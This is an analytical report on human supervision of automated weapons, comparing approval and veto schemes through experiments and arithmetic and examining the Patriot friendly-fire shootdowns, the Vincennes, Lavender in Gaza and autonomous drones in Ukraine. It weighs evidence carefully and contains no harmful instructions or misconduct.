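| The supervisor's answer gets lost | A "yes" never arrives, so the drone doesn't act | A "no" never arrives, so the drone acts |
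| The drone's message gets lost | The drone waits, perhaps without anyone knowing | The drone acts, perhaps without anyone knowing |

A designer can make veto safer by starting the countdown only after the supervisor's screen confirms it is showing the message, and by cancelling the action if the link drops. When jammed, a veto system built this way behaves like an approval system. It won't attack anything without supervision, but an enemy can stop it from attacking at all by jamming the link.

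Rejecting a proposed action can also create work. In the simulation by Mitchell and colleagues, a drone that didn't fire circled over its target until the participant sent it somewhere else. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) cites a study of airline pilots in which more than 75% of reported problems with overriding automation involved reprogramming it rather than taking over by hand.

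A veto is an effective check only if it stops the action and leaves the machine doing something safe, which doesn't always happen. Olson describes the 1994 crash of an Airbus at Nagoya, where the copilot accidentally switched on a mode that makes the aircraft abandon its landing and climb. The pilots kept trying to land, but pushing against the controls didn't override the autopilot as it was then designed. The aircraft pitched up, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

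### Twenty proposals at once

Suppose a convoy drives into the area and all 20 drones propose a strike at once. Each proposal takes the supervisor 20 seconds to review.

With a 30-second veto window, the supervisor finishes one review after 20 seconds and is halfway through the next when time runs out. The other 19 drones act without a completed review. If the software is right 95% of the time, about one of those 19 actions will be wrong on average. The chance that at least one is wrong is 62% if the errors are independent.

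A longer window allows only a few more reviews. The supervisor can finish three of the 20 in 60 seconds and six in two minutes. Reviewing all 20 in 30 seconds would leave a second and a half to judge each strike.

Under approval, no drone acts until the supervisor answers, but in the earlier queueing example the last drone waits 380 seconds for its review to begin, and the average wait is 190 seconds.

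That wait pressures the supervisor to approve without looking. If the targets will be out of reach in two minutes, a careful supervisor gets through six proposals and loses the other 14 targets. A supervisor who spends five seconds on each gets through all 20 in 100 seconds.

| | Full reviews | Actions without a full review | Longest wait for a review to begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto, 30-second window | 1 | 19 | None begins after 30 seconds |
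| Approval, 20 seconds each | 20 | 0 | 380 seconds |
| Approval, 5 seconds each | 0 | Up to 20 | 95 seconds |

A commander who counted only the targets hit would prefer the supervisor who rushed. The records would show no problem either, because a human would have approved every strike. Under veto, a log of what the supervisor opened would at least show that nobody had reviewed 19 of the strikes.

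Both schemes can be made more flexible. Under veto, a button that paused every countdown would let a supervisor who saw the surge coming switch to approval for a few minutes. Under approval, a drone could fly towards its target while it waited for an answer. If the flight took 90 seconds, the supervisor could finish four reviews before the first strike was due, so waiting for approval would not delay any of those four strikes.

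### Why people approve things they haven't checked

The rushed supervisor is hypothetical, but experimenters have seen something similar in a system that required the operator's approval. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* describes work by Dunlap and colleagues (2006) on uncrewed combat aircraft. The software proposed targets and routes, and the operator could accept the plan, reject it or submit another. In one experiment, operators "had become attenuated to automatically accepting the usually correct proposals", so they attacked more non-targets when the level of automation was higher. Dunlap and colleagues tested teams of up to eight aircraft but settled on four for their final design.

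Even people who check a proposal may check the wrong part of it. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict that the pilots should have noticed before letting the automation proceed. Some conflicts arose because the instruction contained incompatible goals, and others because the automation carried out the instruction inappropriately.

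Pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so didn't stop the automation. They did particularly badly when the problem was in how the automation carried out the instruction, and were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback from the automation and to pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do.

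This could happen with an extra action. Olson explains that on some aircraft, changing the landing runway in the flight computer also deletes the altitude limits for the descent. The designers assumed that the aircraft would approach from the opposite direction and need a new descent. But if the controller has only moved the aircraft to a parallel runway, the limits still apply. Pilots can see that the computer has accepted the correct runway, but they often don't notice that the limits are gone.

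In the 20-drone example, suppose the supervisor is asked to approve a plan to send drone 7 to look at a truck. The plan also moves drone 8, which is watching a bridge, to relay drone 7's pictures. The supervisor checks drone 7's route, finds nothing wrong with it and approves the plan, losing the view of the bridge. An approval screen that lists everything a plan will change, including things the supervisor didn't ask for, gives the supervisor a better chance of noticing that drone 8 will leave the bridge.

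Putting the information somewhere on the screen isn't enough. Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the right page still missed the error on it. The page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

This weakens approval as a safeguard, but veto is no better at catching the same errors. A pilot who doesn't expect the altitude limits to vanish has no more reason to veto the change than to refuse approval. Approval still makes the automation wait while pilots check, but that helps only if they know they haven't finished.

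### Experiments on the two schemes

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared manual control, approval and veto. Their participants controlled one to four simulated aircraft in a target-acquisition task, and the researchers also varied the accuracy of the software's advice. Approval had clear performance advantages over both alternatives. *Automation Architecture*, which combines these results with later work by Ruff's group, reports that approval also appeared to give the best ratings for situation awareness and trust with up to four aircraft.

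When the software was less reliable, people trusted it less as the number of aircraft grew, but they trusted it more when they took an active part in planning and carrying out decisions. Approval may therefore have helped partly by keeping people involved. But approval also requires people to answer every proposal, and four aircraft may not produce enough proposals for that to become a problem, so we can't tell from these results which scheme would do better with 20.

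The experiment by Mitchell and colleagues seems at first to favour veto. In the harder of its two sessions, the group with the veto scored significantly higher than the group whose software recommended changes to the schedule. They say that the recommendation group's setup was the closest to approval, and they call its poor score surprising given Ruff's results.

But the recommendation group wasn't really using approval, because its software suggested moving deadlines and participants still had to arm and fire every weapon by hand. Under true approval, the software would have prepared each shot and the participant would only have had to agree to it. The veto group also didn't score significantly higher than the groups that had just a table or a timeline. In the easier session, there was no significant difference between any of the groups, though with three people in each, a real difference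 could easily have gone undetected in either session.

The results don't support the claim in the report's summary that the veto group had more cases in which a drone mistakenly destroyed a friendly target, which would have been a strong argument against veto. These mistakes happened when headquarters had removed a target from the list and a drone fired on it anyway. Across all 12 participants, there was one in the easier session and seven in the harder one. The differences between the groups were far from statistically significant (p = 0.88), and the group that had only a table and fired by hand seemed to make more of these mistakes than the other two.

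The evidence that veto improved awareness is also weak. Observers rated the veto group highest for understanding the current situation, but half of that rating depended on how long drones had waited over targets because the participant had lost track of them. Software that fires by itself removes much of this waiting, whether or not the participant knows what is going on. The researchers also asked participants factual questions during the mission, but dropped the answers because these didn't agree with the observers' ratings.

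The veto didn't free much of people's attention either. Participants who had it answered messages about as slowly as those who had only the table, even though the software armed and fired the weapons. Mitchell and colleagues think these participants needed more mental effort to keep up with events they weren't directing. This may be why the veto reduced the waiting over targets but still left a 36% loss of predicted capacity in the harder session.

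### Does time pressure make people rely on the machine?

The evidence is mixed on whether people in a hurry simply accept whatever the machine proposes. If they did, approval would be a very weak check during a surge.

Olson summarises a review of research on decisions under time pressure. As time gets shorter, people use less information or use it more superficially, give more weight to the sources they consider most important, and settle on one strategy. Their performance gets worse. But time pressure doesn't necessarily make supervisors follow the machine, because some will consider the camera picture more important than the software's label and lean on that instead.

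Olson describes a 1999 simulator study in which time pressure significantly reduced pilots' ability to notice problems in how the automation carried out controllers' instructions. The aircraft received these instructions as digital messages through a system called data link.

The same study tested a system that loaded each instruction into the aircraft's computers automatically. Pilots who used it knew less about what their aircraft was doing. They were less likely to notice when an instruction to descend gave an altitude above their current one. When the aircraft began to climb, their response was slow or misdirected, and some looked for a fault in the autopilot. A supervisor with a few seconds to veto a drone's action could easily use them up in the same way, working out what the drone is doing before considering whether to stop it.

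People in a hurry can also make mistakes without relying on the machine. In the experiment by Mitchell and colleagues, participants struck cancelled targets eight times. Each participant had about two chances to make this mistake in the easier session and three in the harder one, so it happened once in roughly 24 chances and then seven times in roughly 36, though the exact number of chances depended on what each participant did. Some of those who made the mistake were firing by hand, so they can't have been going along with an automatic launch. They may have missed or forgotten a message because they were busy.

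Some people check automated suggestions so carefully that the automation slows them down. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) reports an experiment in which participants planned routes for one or three simulated aircraft, with different amounts of automation. They took longer with a lot of automation because they spent the time verifying an imperfect aid's suggestions. The experiment varied the number of aircraft but not the deadline, so it doesn't show how long people would keep checking this carefully during a surge. It does show that recommendations don't always reduce checking, even when the designer wanted them to.

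Relying on the machine can also be the right choice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software identifies 95% of vehicles correctly, while a person gets 98% right with 20 seconds to decide but only 80% with two seconds. With two seconds, someone who always goes with their own impression will make four times as many mistakes as someone who always accepts the software's label. If the only question is what the vehicle is, the hurried supervisor should accept the label unless something is obviously wrong.

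A supervisor deciding on a strike can also hold fire. The software's label may well be the best available guess about a blurred shape, but that may not be good enough to justify an attack. Lack of time is a reason to trust the software over a glance at the picture, but whether it is also a reason to let the drone act depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

### How often should the machine ask?

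When a supervisor must approve each new plan, their workload depends largely on how often the software prompts them. Planning software can produce a new plan every few seconds, and each may be slightly better than the last. If a person needs 20 seconds to compare two plans, a prompt every 30 seconds takes up 67% of their time, one every 45 seconds takes up 44%, and one every two minutes takes up 17%.

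Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) tested three replanning intervals in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*. One person supervised a network of different kinds of vehicles while software proposed new plans for the group. Participants could also request a new plan at any time. Rapid replanning raised their workload and worsened the system's overall performance. Frequent small improvements to the plan can therefore harm the mission, because the same person also has to identify targets and approve weapon launches.

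But participants generally couldn't wait the full two minutes between plans, according to Clare and colleagues, who describe the same experiment. At least a third ignored the preset intervals, and about 35% found the planning software frustrating. Those who worked with the prompts performed better and had a lower workload than those who ignored them. Ignoring the prompts may not have caused this difference, because people who were already struggling might have started to ignore them. People with video game experience tended to cooperate more with the software, and Cummings and colleagues associate poor results with negative attitudes to drones in general.

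An obvious solution is to let supervisors choose the interval between prompts. Clare and colleagues gave 29 people a dial they could set anywhere from one second to six minutes, or switch off. Each person ran three 15-minute missions, which started with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. All had used the simulation before, some only in a practice session just beforehand.

Participants used the dial in 54 of the 87 missions, but the starting value still had a strong influence:

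| Starting interval | People who never changed it | Average interval during the mission |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 12 of 29 | 65 seconds |
| 45 seconds | 13 of 29 | 70 seconds |
| 120 seconds | 8 of 29 | 102 seconds |

The averages leave out the few missions in which someone switched the prompts off. Missions that started with more frequent prompts had significantly worse results, even though participants could have slowed the prompts at any time. Clare and colleagues credit participants with regulating their own workload successfully. But a designer who lets operators adjust the interval and sets it to 30 seconds by default still makes much of the decision for them.

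Asking less often also has drawbacks. A plan that covers two minutes of changes gives the supervisor more to check than one that covers 30 seconds, and it is more likely to include a change that nobody expected. Long intervals also suit some requests better than others. The vehicles in these experiments could keep following an old plan with little harm, but an operator who looked at strike requests only every two minutes could miss a target that was available for one minute.

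### Choosing what silence means

Approval and veto are both ways of deciding what to do with a proposal that nobody has reviewed. Let p be the chance that the proposal is right, D the cost of delaying a correct action, and H the harm from a wrong one. Letting the machine go ahead is better on average if

p × D > (1 − p) × H

If the software is right 95% of the time, veto is the better default as long as a wrong action does less than 19 times as much harm as delaying a correct one. The threshold is 99 times if the software is right 99% of the time, and four times if it is right 80% of the time.

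Veto is often the better check for a parcel drone. Suppose the software wants to send it around a rain shower. If a correct detour comes too late, the parcel arrives ten minutes late, while an unnecessary detour delays it by five. A supervisor who notices an unnecessary detour a minute later can also turn the drone back. This reversibility makes H smaller and in effect extends the veto past the end of the countdown.

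For a strike on a suspected truck, few people would accept hitting one school bus in exchange for stopping 19 trucks, and the strike can't be undone. Approval is the better default here unless the software becomes accurate enough to outweigh a very large H. Setting the costs in the formula takes moral judgement as well as measurement.

The best argument for veto comes from defence against incoming weapons. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and appears on a ship's radar 15 kilometres away will arrive in 50 seconds. If a supervisor takes 20 seconds to review each proposal to fire, two reviews leave ten seconds for the interceptor. With five missiles in the air, the supervisor would still be reviewing the third proposal when the first missile hit. Firing at a false contact wastes an interceptor, which is far less harmful than failing to stop a real missile, so the ship should fire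 unless someone vetoes it.

H is small only if nothing else is in the sky. Mitchell and colleagues use the example of an officer on a warship who identifies aircraft and gives the launch orders. Under approval, an overloaded officer may give the orders too late to save the ship, while under veto the officer may fail to call off a weapon that is heading for an airliner. With friendly aircraft nearby, the formula may favor approval for a missile battery that should have been on veto the day before. The Patriot crews in Iraq who shot down allied aircraft in 2003 had about 15 seconds to use a veto.

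*Automation Architecture* makes a similar distinction. It says that veto can be effective in time-critical, high-risk settings, such as shutting down a reactor that is close to a dangerous state. Shutting down a healthy reactor unnecessarily is expensive, but much better than leaving a dangerous one running. The paper describes veto as dangerous in military command, where the situation is highly uncertain and people are more likely to accept the machine's decision without checking it.

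The value of p in the formula is uncertain because it comes from past performance, and a surge often means that conditions have changed. If an enemy puts out 20 decoys that all fool the software in the same way, all 20 proposals on the screen may be wrong, even if the software was right 95% of the time in the past. A designer who sets the veto window using data from quiet days will therefore tend to overestimate the software's accuracy at the moments when most proposals go unreviewed.

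One system can use both approval and veto. The simulation used by Clare and colleagues let vehicles swap tasks freely but required approval for new overall plans and every weapon launch. In the surge, software could likewise send a drone around bad weather unless the supervisor objected, but need approval for every strike. This would leave the supervisor more time for decisions that can't be undone.

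When the schemes are mixed, supervisors may forget which one applies. Ruff and Calhoun report two experiments in which participants first assigned tasks to several aircraft and then changed their routes. In the first experiment, participants finished both steps faster when the steps had similar levels of automation than when one was highly automated and the other wasn't. The second experiment gave participants more to do. Results were again better with similar levels, and there was evidence that participants were acting on false beliefs about what the automation was set to do.

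These experiments compared higher and lower levels of automation, not approval and veto. Confusing approval with veto could be much worse, because a supervisor who thinks a drone is waiting for approval, when it is actually counting down to act, will believe that doing nothing is the cautious choice. A fixed, memorable rule, such as "weapons always wait for approval", is probably safer than software that switches between approval and veto based on how busy the supervisor seems.

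## How has supervision of automated weapons worked in war?

The US Army's Patriot air defence system, used in combat since 1991, can either wait for its crew to approve each launch or fire unless they veto it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed two allied aircraft and killed the three people in them. Investigators worked out what the crews saw on their screens, what they could check and how the Army had trained them, so the two cases are unusually well-documented examples of how supervision of an automated weapon can fail.

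### Patriot's two modes

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station. The crew see each object the radar detects as a track, with a symbol showing how the computer has classified it. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that in semi-automatic mode the system fires only if the operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator vetoes. The operator can also abort a missile in flight. Hawley is an Army engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, and much of his account is personal history.

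Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system that the US briefly deployed in the 1970s to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and tracks are harder to classify. Hawley's main complaint is that automatic mode was nearly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence what it did. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode.

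Ballistic missiles changed this, because they arrive too fast for a person to run each step of an interception. According to the Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, computers directed the batteries' responses at the start of the air war against Iraq in January 1991, and soldiers had no part in the decision to fire. Stray signals from friendly surveillance aircraft, jamming equipment and airports caused the radars to show false targets. Engineers eventually solved the problem with software changes and makeshift shrouds for the backs of the radars. The units also switched to a manual mode in which operators decided when to fire.

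Some crews had therefore learned to distrust automatic mode by the end of that war, but Hawley says the Army as a whole came to trust it more because Patriot seemed to have done well. He warned against this in an unpublished paper in 1992. Twelve years later, one of the investigators told him that he had predicted everything that went wrong in 2003.

### The Tornado

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official inquiry into how a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in the early hours of 23 March 2003. The aircraft was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. As it began its descent, the Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for them. The battery sent an electronic IFF (identification friend or foe) query, which friendly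 aircraft are meant to answer automatically, but got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both airmen.

The crew had about one minute to decide, not the 15 seconds that some accounts give Patriot crews for a veto. Nobody skipped the IFF check, but the computer already counted a missing reply as a sign of a hostile missile, so the lack of a reply wasn't independent evidence that the computer was right.

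The Tornado didn't answer the battery's IFF queries for two reasons. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted form of IFF and a simpler unencrypted one. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show, so it couldn't answer the encrypted query. The battery couldn't use the simpler form because nobody had loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which may have made the codes harder to obtain. The battery's crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they couldn't see who else was flying where.

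The criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile were also too broad. They covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado met them. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had also focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. Waiting was also dangerous, because a real anti-radiation missile could have destroyed the radar and killed people nearby.

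*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's IFF. The British inquiry agreed that a working encrypted reply would have prevented the attack, but listed the IFF failure as one of eight contributory factors. The longer list is more useful because equipment will sometimes fail in war. The crew might have recognised the aircraft as friendly despite its broken IFF if they had had tighter criteria, the missing codes or a view of the wider airspace.

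### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before the system fired. Hawley explains that they kept batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. According to Hawley, the officer directing the battle from the battalion's command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker found no ballistic missile and locked on to a nearby US Navy F/A-18. The jet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

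On this account, the officer had just made the last decision needed before firing, but he thought there would be another. He either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or had forgotten. Under the standby arrangement, a person in effect had to approve firing rather than veto it, but the order that gave approval sounded like an order to get ready.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different account from Central Command. One battery mistook the aircraft for a missile and told the command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. The batteries and the command centre grew more confident from each other's reports, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

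The accounts disagree about whether the command centre meant to fire. Hawley explains how operators could have confused an aircraft with a much faster missile, which Central Command's summary does not. But he was writing 14 years later, to argue that the Army had misunderstood automation. His account suggests a need for clearer orders and displays, while Central Command's suggests a need for a way to stop several people from treating one another's mistakes as confirmation.

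Agreement between two radars is good evidence only if they don't fail for the same reason. Suppose each has a one-in-1,000 chance of showing a false missile at a given moment. The chance that both show one at the same time is one in a million if their errors are independent, but one in 1,000 if the same interference always affects both. A supervisor faces the same problem when five drones with identical software all label a vehicle as a truck.

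Hawley reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair, since the evidence that seemed clear to the board had not been clear at the time. Central Command announced in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Two wrong launches out of eleven

Patriot batteries also engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. The board counted eight interceptions as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the missiles caused any damage or deaths among coalition forces.

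Including the two aircraft, there were 11 engagements, and two of them (18%) were mistakes. Yet the system rarely mistook an aircraft for a missile. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and there were about 60 Patriot units. If every unit had observed every sortie, there would have been about 2.5 million opportunities for a mistake, with fewer than one in a million leading to a launch. The true rate was higher because no unit could see every flight, but the board still put the possible observations in the millions.

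A very low error rate can produce a high share of wrong launches when real targets are rare. Friendly aircraft flew more than 4,000 sorties for every missile Iraq fired. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, and the same two mistakes had occurred, only 0.2% of launches would have been wrong. The board noted that largely automatic operation would be needed against heavy missile attacks, which didn't come.

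The supervisor needs to know the chance that a missile symbol represents a real missile, which is p in the formula for choosing between approval and veto. When that chance is 9 in 11, veto is the better default only if a wrong launch does less than 4.5 times as much harm as delaying a correct one. Eleven engagements are too few for a precise estimate, and nobody knew the figure beforehand. But it was a mistake to train crews to trust the system without asking how many real missiles they could expect among so many friendly aircraft.

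### What changed after 2003

The quickest change was to take the decision away from the crews. After the second shooting, the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, banned them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The batteries did not fire again in that campaign. Hawley points out that crews often have too little time to ask permission to stop a ballistic missile, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight. The rule caused no losses because no more ballistic missiles came. He wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

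The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training. It also wanted the encrypted IFF fixed because it had performed very poorly in the war and in many earlier exercises. The British recommended checking every aircraft's IFF with a control authority after take-off and changing the Tornado so that its cockpit would warn the crew of every type of IFF failure.

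More control would have done little to help the crew that shot down the Tornado, because they already had a minute to decide and could have held their fire. They lacked evidence that the symbol might be wrong, and the habit of looking for it. In a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years. Some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air had declined.

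Hawley credits the Army with accepting that the system could be wrong. The Army added checks to the firing decision, used incidents like those of 2003 in training, and taught crews how to question the computer's classification. But it didn't lengthen training much, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became truly proficient. In tests of later software, similar incidents happened when events didn't go as planned. Hawley concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated.

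He doesn't think people should approve every launch. A mass missile attack could overwhelm them, and a crew that distrusts the system too much may not let it act in time. He is also unsure what training would adequately prepare people to supervise such a system, because they are so bad at staying alert and stepping in.

### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), the ship's Aegis combat system collected accurate data, but the crew misread it.

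The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, which served both civilian and military aircraft. Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. One of its guns had jammed, its helicopter had come under fire, and an Iranian patrol aircraft seemed to be in position to guide an attack. The captain also commanded two other warships. By the time he learned of the aircraft that had left Bandar Abbas, he had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire.

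The crew's beliefs, some of which the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reported, differed from the facts in almost every important respect:

| | What the crew believed | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | An F-14 fighter | An Airbus A300 |
| IFF signal | A code used by Iranian F-14s | A civilian code from take-off until the missile hit |
| Altitude | Descending | Climbing through 13,500 feet |
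| Speed | A fighter's speed | 383 knots, slightly above an Airbus's usual climbing speed |

The F-14 label probably came from a mistake with the identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment. An operator had aimed the query at Bandar Abbas and had to move it by hand to follow the aircraft. Unusual atmospheric conditions may have let him pick up a reply from a different aircraft near the airfield. One officer suggested that the contact might be an airliner, but nobody else challenged the label.

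The altitude error is harder to explain. The captain received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. Then, 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire, a crew member began reporting that it was descending. Three others believed this too, though they may not have concluded it independently. The investigators couldn't reconcile this belief with the recorded data. Rear Admiral Fogarty, who led the investigation, suggested that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" had played a major role.

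Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that these errors changed the outcome. He argued that without the F-14 label, the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe was defending the captain, and nobody can test his claim. But he was right that the crew presumed danger. Their orders were to treat every track from Iran as an assumed enemy, so they needed evidence that this one was harmless.

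The airliner didn't answer repeated radio warnings from Vincennes. Its silence was weak evidence of a threat, although it seemed to confirm one, much as the Tornado's silence did 15 years later. According to the findings of fact in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air*, US ships' warnings didn't clearly identify which aircraft they were addressing, and civilian aircraft normally had no equipment to detect a warship's radar locking on to them.

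Experience may have misled the crew too. US ships in the Gulf had issued 150 challenges in the previous month, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Anyone who remembered those challenges would expect an unknown aircraft to be military. But ten civilian flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas that day, while F-14s had flown one patrol a day from there over the previous week. F-4 fighters also used the airfield, so the true odds are uncertain, but an airliner was a plausible explanation.

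Crowe recommended redesigning the screens to support rapid decisions and studying a display that would show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Pentagon planned to modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests, but the Pentagon did not discipline anyone.

General advice to be sceptical of automation might have saved the Tornado, but it wouldn't have helped the airliner, which might have been saved if the crew that shot it down had trusted the computer more. Both crews needed to know which of the computer's outputs were measurements, such as altitude, and which were classifications based on assumptions about the enemy.

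### Was it the crew or the software?

Bad software can lead operators to make mistakes, though investigations often begin with the operators themselves. *Machine Failing* (2024) makes this case using the Vincennes and Patriot shootings, along with the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John McCain and an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy at first blamed the McCain's crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. In its review of the collision, the Navy criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on operators trained on older equipment.

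A more recent friendly-fire investigation put more emphasis on the people. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea after mistaking it for an incoming missile. Both aviators ejected. The Navy's investigation, released a year later, concluded that the captain was wrong to fire, given all the information available. It also criticised a lack of training with the rest of the carrier group and found that others in the control room had failed to speak up forcefully. As on the Vincennes, having several people in the room didn't guarantee that anyone would correct the mistake.

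### Lavender and the 20 seconds

The dispute over automated targeting in Gaza is about how carefully Israeli officers checked people whom software had marked as possible targets. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported in *+972 Magazine* that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. According to the report, the officers knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

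If that is accurate, the check could catch only a small share of the errors, because confirming that someone is a man doesn't distinguish a fighter from a brother who has borrowed his phone. Reviewing all 37,000 names at this speed would have taken officers about 206 hours, and about 3,700 of the names would have been errors. The report doesn't establish that officers reviewed or attacked everyone on the list.

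The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would comply with international law and the military's own rules.

These accounts conflict over what Lavender was, but not necessarily over how long officers took, because the military described what its rules required and the officer described what happened in practice. Elizabeth Dwoskin reported in the Washington Post in December 2024 that an officer had to sign off on any recommendation from the military's data-processing systems. That suggests the software didn't choose targets alone, but an officer could sign off after 20 seconds or 20 minutes. One anonymous officer's description also can't show what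 was typical. Records of how long officers spent on each target, and how many they rejected, would be much better evidence.

Israeli personnel showed algorithm aversion in the *Black Box Warfare* experiments. This doesn't refute the report, because someone who rejects AI advice in an experiment may still accept it when superiors want thousands of targets.

### Who chooses targets in Ukraine?

Ukraine also uses software to find large numbers of targets. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief describes Avengers, a system that analyses video from drones and other cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. It doesn't fire weapons. People validate the targets and decide which are worth the ammunition. The article warns that exhausted analysts may end up approving whatever the software finds.

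A total of 12,000 targets a week isn't enough to show whether people check each one seriously. At 20 seconds each, the checks would take about 67 hours, or less than two people's working week. At five minutes each, they would take 1,000 hours, which is full-time work for 25 people. A country at war could find 25 analysts, so whether the checks are serious also depends on staffing and on how many targets arrive at once.

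According to The Cipher Brief, Ukraine's Octopus interceptors can detect and destroy an incoming Russian drone without a person approving each interception, under rules that people set beforehand. The argument for this is the same as for veto in missile defence, and it is weaker for the same reason when friendly aircraft are nearby.

The swarms reported in attacks on ground targets are still small. In Swarmer's three-drone attack, the operator had already found the target, so a person made the main decision beforehand and the software worked out how to carry out the attack. The company claims to have run larger tests, but these don't show how many targets one operator could check in combat.

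Jamming can cut a drone off from its operator partway through a mission. Auterion, whose Nemyx software coordinates attack drones, claims that each drone will continue its task even if it loses all contact with the operator, according to the Polish technology site Chip.pl. If the task is to hit a truck the operator has already chosen, the drone resembles a missile that nobody can call back. If the task is to search an area and attack any truck it finds, the software chooses the target after supervision has ended. The Pentagon's 2012 directive made a similar distinction when it barred semi-autonomous weapons that had lost contact from attacking targets nobody had selected.

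Drone operators are under attack, which gives Ukraine another reason to automate. One brigade reportedly lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week. Ukraine's defence minister wants operators to control drones from anywhere in the country, and eventually wants the drones to be fully autonomous. Moving operators to safety would keep people in charge of the drones only while the connection holds.

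The Cipher Brief also reports that both sides in the 2026 US and Israeli war with Iran have used thousands of cheap, semi-autonomous attack drones. Their use does not show how AI helped to choose targets or how carefully anyone reviewed those targets.

### Have drones already killed without supervision?

*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes two incidents as evidence that weapons have killed autonomously. In one, in 2024, ten drones flew into a field near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine and killed at least two soldiers. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that AI had identified the targets and that his side could expect everything in the selected area to die.

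If he is right, software chose whom to attack within an area that people had chosen. But this is a manufacturer's account of what drones can do. Wreckage and bodies would show that drones had killed soldiers, but not whether an operator had picked the targets or confirmed them over a video link. To check that, investigators would need the drones' software and records of their communications.

There is better evidence that nobody was supervising in the second incident. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia region. Forensic analysis found that it had no link to an operator and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building on the way and exploded near people sheltering.

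An autonomous drone killed these people, but the description doesn't suggest that its software decided to attack them. Humans had chosen the type of target in advance, and the drone apparently crashed before reaching it. A supervisor with a working link might have steered the drone away from the building or called off the attack. In the first incident, software may have selected people to kill, but the evidence comes from a drone maker. In this one, forensic evidence shows that nobody was in control, but the deaths seem to have resulted from a navigation failure.

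### American tests of one-to-many control

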